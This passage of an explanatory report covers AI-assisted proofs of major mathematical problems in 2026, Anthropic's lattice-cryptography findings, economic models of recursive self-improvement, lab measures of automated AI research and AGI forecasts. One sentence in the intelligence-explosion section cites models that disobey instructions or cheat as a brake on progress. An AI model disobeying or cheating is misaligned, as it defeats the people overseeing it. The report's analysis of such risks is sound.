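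Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. At one point the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, but the corresponding Lean code needs five, so it proves something weaker. Elsewhere the code reaches a different bound by a different argument. The researchers don't claim the paper is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore very probably true, but the paper needs the same review as any other.

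Its value to mathematicians is less clear. "The paper is not written for humans," Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. Researchers had hoped that a solution would give them new tools for understanding turbulence, but they need to understand the argument to get those tools.

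### The Riemann Hypothesis

On the day he and Buckmaster announced their fluid result, Alpöge also released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to other complex numbers. Apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the hypothesis places every zero on the line where the real part of s is ½. This limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is wrong by at most 1.1 million. The actual error is about 38,000.

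Alpöge chose the approach, which builds on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. He found a substitute for a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers, and Claude worked out how long a crucial chain of transformations had to be, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a paper because the machine-written draft exceeded 250,000 pages.

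Outsiders checked the proof within a day. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in it on four grounds:

- The statement was the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts had vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

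Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that all 175,187 files compiled in a separate check at the University of Waterloo, and that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Using several checkers is a sensible precaution. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) had described a bug that let all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 accept a bogus proof. A bug in one checker is unlikely to be in all of them, so an error in the Riemann proof now seems very unlikely.

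Understanding the proof will take much longer. Alpöge admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI tools, but it relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge and wrote that work on the hypothesis could now begin.

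The proof confirms many results that assumed the hypothesis, but mathematicians had mainly hoped a proof would bring new ideas. AI may not have been necessary. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Alessandro Maria Masullo had privately shared a 900-page draft proof written without AI months earlier. Mathematicians are still checking that draft.

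### Hundreds of results at once

In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results from an early version of Astra. OpenAI first said that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. According to Scientific American, experts then found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean can check that a proof is correct, but not whether it is as original as its announcement suggests.

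On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results, possibly because some results have more than one manuscript. Many manuscripts came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors. Specialists will need far longer to judge the papers than agents took to write them, so neither number is a count of confirmed discoveries.

Larger claims followed on 26 October. OpenAI said its model had proved the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture concerns how little space a needle needs to point in every direction. OpenAI also claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. It released the model's output for both claims.

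The third claim concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium problem asks for a proof that the theory is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only the first part. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five outside physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the proof on 10 November after checking that the Lean statement matched the problem. The committee published about a million lines of code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which its members "do not claim to fully understand".

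Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, called the result a "very important milestone" but doubted that it would change how physicists work. The result builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten knows of no such foundation for the second half of the problem and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off".

### Anthropic's lattice papers

Much of today's encryption would fail against a large quantum computer, which nobody has built yet. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published replacements, including ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. A typical problem is to find a secret list of numbers s from

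b = A·s + e (mod q)

where A and b are public, e is a list of small random errors, and "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after division by q. Without the errors, ordinary algebra would reveal s. ML-KEM and ML-DSA build A from a repeating pattern to save space and time, which also gives attackers a pattern to exploit. Experts call these structured lattices.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers with results that unreleased Claude models had found. One gives a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems faster than any known method, but only for keys far larger than those in use. As a hypothetical example, a method that takes n⁵⁰ steps is faster than one that takes 2ⁿ steps only when n exceeds about 440. At n = 100, the first method takes 10¹⁰⁰ steps, compared with about 10³⁰ for the second.

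The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 researchers, assessed the work and described the computation needed to attack today's standards as "galactic". Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would not break the smallest versions, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*. The group expects improvements to the algorithm but does not know whether they could ever make an attack practical. It advised organisations to continue the move to post-quantum encryption and to combine schemes based on different mathematics, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. It also asked NIST to standardise a wider range of methods.

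Anthropic had shown its findings to several members of the group before publication, which gave them time to study the work. The group still needs confirmation, however, from cryptographers who had no early access. Anthropic also released Lean versions of the main claims, which help establish that the mathematics is right.

The result is mainly a warning. Anthropic says that it has slightly less long-term confidence in structured lattices, and that the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, which are slower to use. Organisations that can replace an encryption method quickly will be safer if someone finds a practical attack.

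Rumours did more immediate harm than the algorithm. On Friday 27 November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a major breakthrough was coming but would not endanger systems in use. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) and The Free Press Journal reported that an Anthropic engineer linked to the review group's website on Sunday without explanation, and that people online began to fear AI had broken the encryption that protects banks and cryptocurrencies. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why Anthropic had left it to "random folks like me" to reassure the public, according to The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026). Careful early review may have made rumours more likely, since each extra reader of a draft could start one.

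### An enzyme system and AlphaFold

AlphaFold is the best example of a discovery tool with strong outside checks. Every two years, the organisers of the CASP contest publish the amino acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet released. Teams predict the shapes, and independent judges compare the predictions with the measurements. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and a score of about 90 is comparable to laboratory results. Google DeepMind later published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of its researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold was trained on about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had measured over decades.

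The outside evidence for a newer claim in biology is less clear. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). "Helped to discover" could mean anything from supplying the central idea to analysing someone else's data. To judge Claude's contribution, outsiders would need to compare the group's earlier results with what Claude added.

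Like Buckmaster's dispute, this one involves unpublished work that researchers had entered into a company's product. Scientists who fear losing credit may keep their best ideas out of these tools.

### A large software port and two research projects

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and Anthropic has owned it since December 2025. In 2026 AI agents ported it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. One engineer supervised the port, which covered 535,496 lines of code and took 11 days.

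That is almost 49,000 lines a day. At 500 lines an hour, a fast pace for code review, reading all the code once would take about 27 working weeks. The engineer must therefore have relied heavily on automated checks. These suit a port well because the old program defines the right behaviour, so software can run both versions and compare the results. The port is good evidence that agents can carry out a huge, well-specified job, but weak evidence that they can decide what is worth building.

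Anthropic used dozens of Claude agents to write a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had already proved in the 1990s. The agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who holds a five-year grant to do the same job, compiled the code himself but said we learn nothing about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

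Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions behind two unpublished AI papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

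Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and newer models may do better. The original authors may also have favoured their own approach. Still, the result fits METR's finding that models are weaker at judgment than at coding. An agent can run an experiment correctly but still choose the wrong experiment or conclude too much from the results.

### How often attempts succeed

One confirmed success is enough to show that something is possible, so the Navier–Stokes result shows that AI agents can solve a Millennium problem. But if a company tries 1,000 problems and publishes only the 30 it solves, readers can't tell whether its model solved 3% of the problems it tried or 90%.

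In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding its ten August results cost roughly $2,000 in tokens. That figure covers only the tokens needed for the solutions. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without success. The cost of a discovery should include those failed attempts.

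Two tests avoid this problem because the number of attempts is known. In February, outside experts set ten research-level problems for the First Proof challenge, and OpenAI tried all of them. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI judged at least five of its proofs likely to be correct and said it was no longer confident in a sixth. The problems were probably easier than unsolved ones, because the experts already had solutions to them.

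Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set consists of 68 open problems from the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. On a fixed budget, AI solved two, or 2.9%. If the 68 were a random sample of such problems, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be about 0.4% to 10%. A bigger budget might raise the rate, since OpenAI spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes alone. But a model given one open problem and an ordinary budget will probably fail to solve it, even though the same technology has produced hundreds of published results.

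## Economic models of growth and self-accelerating research

Economists who agree about what current AI does can still disagree enormously about its effect on growth. Their forecasts range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to explosive growth, in which world output would rise by 30% or more a year instead of today's 3%. Most of the gap comes from whether they treat AI as a tool that makes existing tasks cheaper or as a substitute for workers, including the researchers whose discoveries make economies grow.

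### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known low forecast is Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which the MIT economist first circulated in 2024, the year he shared the Nobel Prize. It rests on Hulten's theorem, a result from the 1970s. If a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by roughly the share of the economy those tasks make up, multiplied by the average cost saving:

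4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66% over ten years

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

Each input is the product of two estimates. Earlier research suggested that AI could help with about 20% of the work in the economy, and a study of computer vision found that automation would be profitable for about 23% of such tasks. Multiplying the two gives 4.6%. For the cost saving, Acemoglu averaged two experiments in which AI saved 14% of labour in customer support and 40% in writing, which gives 27%. Labour makes up only a little over half of costs, so the overall saving is 14.4%.

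Acemoglu thought even 0.66% might be too high, because the experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and check. Allowing for harder tasks lowered the figure to 0.53%. GDP would rise somewhat more than productivity, by about 1% over the decade, because firms would also invest more. MIT Sloan quotes him calling this a "nontrivial, but modest effect", and he kept the estimate in the 2025 journal version.

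### What the critics change

Many critics accept the formula and dispute the inputs. The table changes one input at a time, to show how much each matters.

| Assumption | Share of economy affected | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| AI pays for every task it can help with | 19.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| It also saves 40% of labour, as in the writing experiment | 19.9% | 21.3% | 4.2% |
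| It can also help with half of all work | 50% | 21.3% | 10.7% |

Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies Acemoglu's framework to a wider range of occupations and estimates a productivity gain of 1.5% by 2035. In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used other published values for the framework's inputs and got a median gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, or about 7% over a decade. Their estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with Acemoglu's result at the bottom. Goldman Sachs assumed that AI could automate about a quarter of current work and forecast a 7% rise in world GDP over ten years.

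The 23% is probably the weakest of Acemoglu's inputs by now. It came from computer vision systems that each firm would have had to pay to customize, whereas a general-purpose model can do many jobs for a few dollars per million tokens. Still, even the last row of the table amounts to only about 1% a year, which would be a very large effect for one technology but far from explosive growth.

A different objection is that the formula leaves out the most important effects. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but dismisses its use in research in a single sentence. It argues that even a mild change, such as more fields making advances with compute-intensive deep learning, could double productivity growth. Hulten's theorem works best for small improvements to existing tasks, so it can't determine what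 happens if AI speeds up invention.

### The work that stays human

Bottlenecks are the main reason to expect modest effects even from very capable AI. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI can do 80 of them.

| Speed of AI on its 80 hours | Total time | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as fast as a person | 28 hours | 3.6 times |
| 1,000 times as fast | 20.1 hours | 5.0 times |
| Instant | 20 hours | 5 times |

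Making AI a hundred times faster speeds up the whole job only a little, because people still need 20 hours for the rest of the work. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic encountered it when Claude began to write most of the company's code and human code review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Optimists are unimpressed by this limit because it rises as AI learns to do more of the work. If AI learns to do half of the remaining 20 hours, the limit rises from 5 times to 10, and if it learns to do all of them, there is no limit. The disagreement is therefore largely about how quickly the last human tasks will disappear, and whether some never will because the law requires a person or customers want one.

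In a 2017 paper, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to whole economies. As automated goods become cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on what is still slow to produce, so essential tasks that are hard to improve determine how fast the economy grows. Over the past two centuries, economies have automated farming and much of manufacturing without explosive growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones showed that steady automation of this kind can be consistent with steady growth.

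### When AI also does the research

The same paper describes how growth could explode. Normally an economy can build more machines but not more researchers, and finding new ideas takes ever more researchers because the easy ones are found first. If machines could do all the research, more output would pay for more machines, which would produce more ideas and then more output. In the model, growth would accelerate without limit as long as ideas did not become harder to find too quickly.

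Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu extended this argument in 2023 to AI that can replace people across the economy. If an economy doubles its machines and AI workers, its output doubles even without new ideas. If the additional AI researchers also raise productivity by 10%, output rises to 2.2 times its original level, and reinvesting the extra makes the next doubling faster. The human workforce cannot grow this way because doubling output does not double the population. Erdil and Besiroglu considered explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but did not think the evidence justified high confidence. Regulation, shortages of energy or materials, and people's preference for having humans do certain work could prevent it.

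A more recent model requires much less automation for explosive growth. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, automating 13% of tasks in every sector could be enough, because better AI, more computing power and higher output reinforce one another. By Acemoglu's formula, the same amount of automation would add at most a few per cent to output. Almost all of the difference comes from the feedback, so it matters a great deal whether anyone can measure it.

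### The feedback argument, premise by premise

The place to look first is AI research, where models are already heavily used and companies can put an improvement to work at once. The claim that progress there could accelerate by itself depends on four premises:

1. More capable AI increases the amount of useful research that gets done.
2. The added research finds improvements faster than the remaining ones become harder to find.
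3. Those improvements make the next models more capable.
4. Nothing else the work needs, such as computing power, data or human judgment, runs short.

When AI helps with AI research, progress accelerates only if each gain increases the amount of research being done by more than it increases the research needed for the next gain. Suppose the next doubling of algorithmic efficiency (the capability developers get from a given amount of training compute) takes 12 months, and each doubling makes the following one require 1.5 times as much research. If each doubling also makes AI good enough to double the monthly amount of research, the following doubling takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months, the one after that 6.75, and so on. These intervals add up to 48 months, so in theory there would be infinitely many doublings in four years. Economists call this an intelligence explosion, though in reality some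 limit would intervene. But if each doubling raises the monthly amount of research only 1.2 times, the following doubling takes 15 months and the one after that almost 19, so progress slows even though AI is helping more than ever.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turned this into a condition that companies could measure. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

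r × e × c > 1

Here r is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The second term, e, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third, c, is the number of index points added by each 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency.

Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1. Epoch's data suggest that c is about 6.5. The condition then becomes e > 1/6.5, which means that a model one point better than its predecessor would have to make research more than about 15% more productive.

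To estimate the current value, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points over the same period, which works out to a productivity gain of 9% per point, compounded. They think the survey answer is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is not currently strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger.

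That conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. One estimate they cite has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would raise r to 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%, below the current 9%. But technical workers in a METR survey reported being only 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI, which works out at 2% to 4% per point. On those numbers, the loop would have to be 3.5 to 7 times as strong. Naam's estimate in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* is close to this: the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger.

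### The case for an explosion

Two weeks later, 22 researchers, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that full automation would change the scale of research as well as its cost. A leading company has a few thousand researchers. Once AI matched the best of them, the company could run as many copies as its chips allowed, the equivalent of millions of people, and each new model would improve all the copies at once.

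Estimates of r, the returns to research, range from about 1.2 to 1.9 in studies of three areas of AI research, according to 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a report on a Chinese financial news site. If AI did all the research and these returns persisted, progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half.

This estimate is conditional, and press reports often left out the conditions. Chan and colleagues do not claim that the explosion has begun, though they think the newest systems are probably approaching the turning point, as reported in Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026). They also list factors that could slow it, such as models that disobey instructions or cheat, and shortages of data and computing power.

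The two papers disagree less than their tone suggests. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold falls from 15% to 13% if r is 1.2, and to 8% if r is 1.9. The larger difference is that Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's AI is enough to sustain an acceleration, while Chan and colleagues mostly ask what would follow if AI could do all the research.

### What could stop the loop

Computing power for experiments is the most obvious shortage. In 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research compute for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips would lack the compute to test most of their ideas. It is unknown whether better ideas can make up for fewer experiments. One study of how well researchers and experimental compute substitute for each other was inconclusive.

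Some algorithmic improvements also work only at a large scale. If better algorithms help only when training runs keep growing, automated research will stall once compute stops growing.

AI may also help with only part of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduces the cost of that process to nothing, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call such a limited gain a growth spurt, and an observer could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion while it is happening. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare agents to a robot that picks the low apples and leaves the high ones to people. The first harvest looks impressive but gives little idea of how well the robot will pick the higher apples.

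Time is a further limit. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that economic models tend to neglect how long each cycle of self-improvement takes. A better algorithm cannot help find the next one until someone has trained a model with it, and training a large model takes three months or more. In the earlier example, if a doubling could never take less than three months, the intervals would stop shrinking there. Efficiency would then grow 16-fold a year but never become infinite. Ord points out that growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity, a possibility the debate has mostly ignored.

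### How the laboratories measure automated research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. The evidence has to come from inside AI companies, which choose what to measure and publish.

Anthropic's best-known figure is the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that it does the work with only high-level human supervision. This share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure depends on Claude's judgment of how much Claude did. It also measures a share of work rather than a gain in speed. If the 26% refers to working time and Claude did its part instantly, the research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true gain could be higher, because Claude also helps with the rest, or lower, because people have to check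 its work.

Under a separate test for pace, Anthropic has committed to stronger security and monitoring by the time AI doubles the pace of the company's research progress. Its August risk report concluded that its models had not reached that threshold. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with the model in September, also found no sustained doubling but, as Zvi noted, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

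In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Rodriguez reports a higher estimate from METR's later investigation of the company. METR's best guess is that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. It thinks new data, extra hiring or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it has lasted. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already passed the threshold it set for itself.

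This is the best outside evidence so far, but it applies to work that is easy to measure, and METR's reasons for the 80% are mostly redacted. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one, so AI made research roughly 1.7 times as fast. The evidence also doesn't show that the loop sustains itself, which would mean that research kept accelerating even if Anthropic stopped adding chips and staff. Nobody has observed that because the company keeps adding both.

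OpenAI measures how often agents complete tasks by themselves, and the results vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Monitoring is useful, but it is the kind of easy gain that Cunningham and Shetty compare to a low-hanging apple.

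OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's staff and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Researchers who would accept the first trade must believe that 60% of the team with agents can do at least as much as the whole team without them, or about 1.7 times as much per person. A question about giving up staff or computing power is harder to answer carelessly than one about time saved, but the answers are still beliefs, and programmers have badly misjudged AI's effect on their own speed before.

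Among these measures, the pace of capability gains bears most directly on the argument. Code output is a poor substitute, since Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, while METR estimates that overall progress sped up about twofold. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence available to outsiders depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Existing transparency laws don't focus on automated research.

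### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University doubt that faster progress in the laboratories would transform the economy quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, whose large effects took decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products from them, and adopting those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change their procedures, staff need to learn new skills, and hospitals or airlines must be sure that a system is safe. Factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work, which took about 40 years.

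Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep control of important decisions, so that more and more jobs consist of directing and checking AI. They think an intelligence explosion is unlikely to bring sudden power over the world, because knowledge about messy human affairs comes from experience, and people limit how fast anyone can gain that knowledge by experimenting on them.

One reply is that AI is spreading faster than electricity did, because it needs no new wiring and ChatGPT reached hundreds of millions of people within three years. Usage records only partly support this. Many firms and workers use AI, but few have reorganised their work around it, which was the step that took longest with electricity.

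A more serious reply is that self-accelerating research doesn't need wide adoption. A few companies could run the whole research loop on their own computers while hospitals were still testing last year's products. Critics such as Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid progress, add that the resulting system could be dangerous before most of the economy had changed. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that developers also need feedback from real use, and that a system's capability is different from its power to affect the world.

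Both sides could be right about different things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, and broad ones, which raise economic output. Self-accelerating research needs only the narrow ones. AI could improve very fast at mathematics, code and other work that a program can check, while offices, building sites and clinics change at an ordinary speed. They consider this more likely in the near term than broad acceleration. However, a narrow system might also discover a way for models to learn efficiently from experience, and progress would then spread much further.

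In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint statement with members of the AI Futures Project. The two groups agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, and that strong AGI, if it arrived in the near future, would not be normal. They still disagreed about whether it was likely to arrive that soon.

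## Surveys and forecasts of when AGI will arrive

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive range from 2027 to the end of this century. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, but much of it comes from forecasters answering different questions at different times.

### The main forecasts

The largest survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has run it four times since 2016. AI Impacts published the newest edition in September 2026, but the 1,580 researchers answered in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). They gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2042, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The corresponding date was 2061 in the first survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

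The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, company staff, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", who have outstanding records at predicting events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert forecast AGI for 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, has two questions about when AI will pass a fixed set of tests. A "weakly general" AI has to pass several tests on a computer, including a school exam and an old video game. The "first general AI system" also needs the robotic skill to assemble a model car, which helps to explain why forecasters expect it four years later.

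The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gives the earliest dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all of the group's forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best researchers without AI.

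Individual forecasts vary just as widely. Anthropic said in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" by early 2027. The writer Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, gives a median of 2034 in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Median or stated date |
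|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Scott Alexander | 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
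| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI | About 2035 |
| AI Impacts, 1,580 researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
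| AI Impacts, same survey | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 |

### How much the definition explains

The Forecasting Research Institute's demanding definition of AGI requires a commercial system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system can cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A single occupation in which AI fell short would delay AGI under this definition, whereas Alexander's allows AI to fail at a tenth of knowledge-work jobs. A superhuman AI researcher has to excel in only one field, so someone could expect it in 2027 and still expect the institute's AGI much later.

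Differing definitions explain only part of the gap. The AI Futures forecasters also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. That milestone is about as demanding as the institute's definition of AGI, yet the institute's median expert gave AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039. The panel answered in the spring, before METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, but its members would have had to revise their forecasts greatly to match the AI Futures Project's.

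Most of these forecasts also concern what AI could do rather than what people will use it for. Alexander expects a further delay before AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance that the delay is less than three years and a 50% chance that it is less than ten.

### Every task or every occupation

The 2042 and 2098 dates come from the same survey. Both questions were about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 56 years later.

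The previous edition, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers and showed the same pattern, with forecasts of 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. The occupation estimate is unstable, since it had been 2164 only a year earlier.

AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, though differences in the definitions and questions may contribute. The order of the questions is one possible cause. Before answering about all occupations, researchers had to consider several specific jobs, including one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may have made full automation seem further away.

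Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts gave some researchers fixed probabilities and asked for years, such as the year by which the chance would reach 50%. It gave others fixed periods, such as 20 years, and asked for probabilities, which tends to produce later dates. AI Impacts then fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. The result summarizes very different opinions, and few of the researchers may have given an answer close to it.

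AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests replacing the single year with a range. Pooling the task and occupation questions from an earlier survey gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range represents the answers far better than "2047" does, though it is harder to quote.

### What a conditional forecast means

The institute asked its panel of experts how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%. The institute also asked when this would happen if it did, and the median answer was 2050.

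To get the overall chance by 2050, multiply the two:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The forecast therefore implies a 40% chance by 2050, not 50%. Under the same condition, the panel also gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, which become overall chances of 20% and 60%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50. Since 62.5% is halfway between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065, the overall median is about 2057.

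This calculation is approximate because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. But a headline that gives 2050 without the condition makes AGI sound about seven years closer than the panel's answers imply. The forecast event is also unusual. After the first system qualifies, a panel could take years to agree that AGI exists, and the dispute over GPT-6 Astra suggests that it might.

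### Who answers

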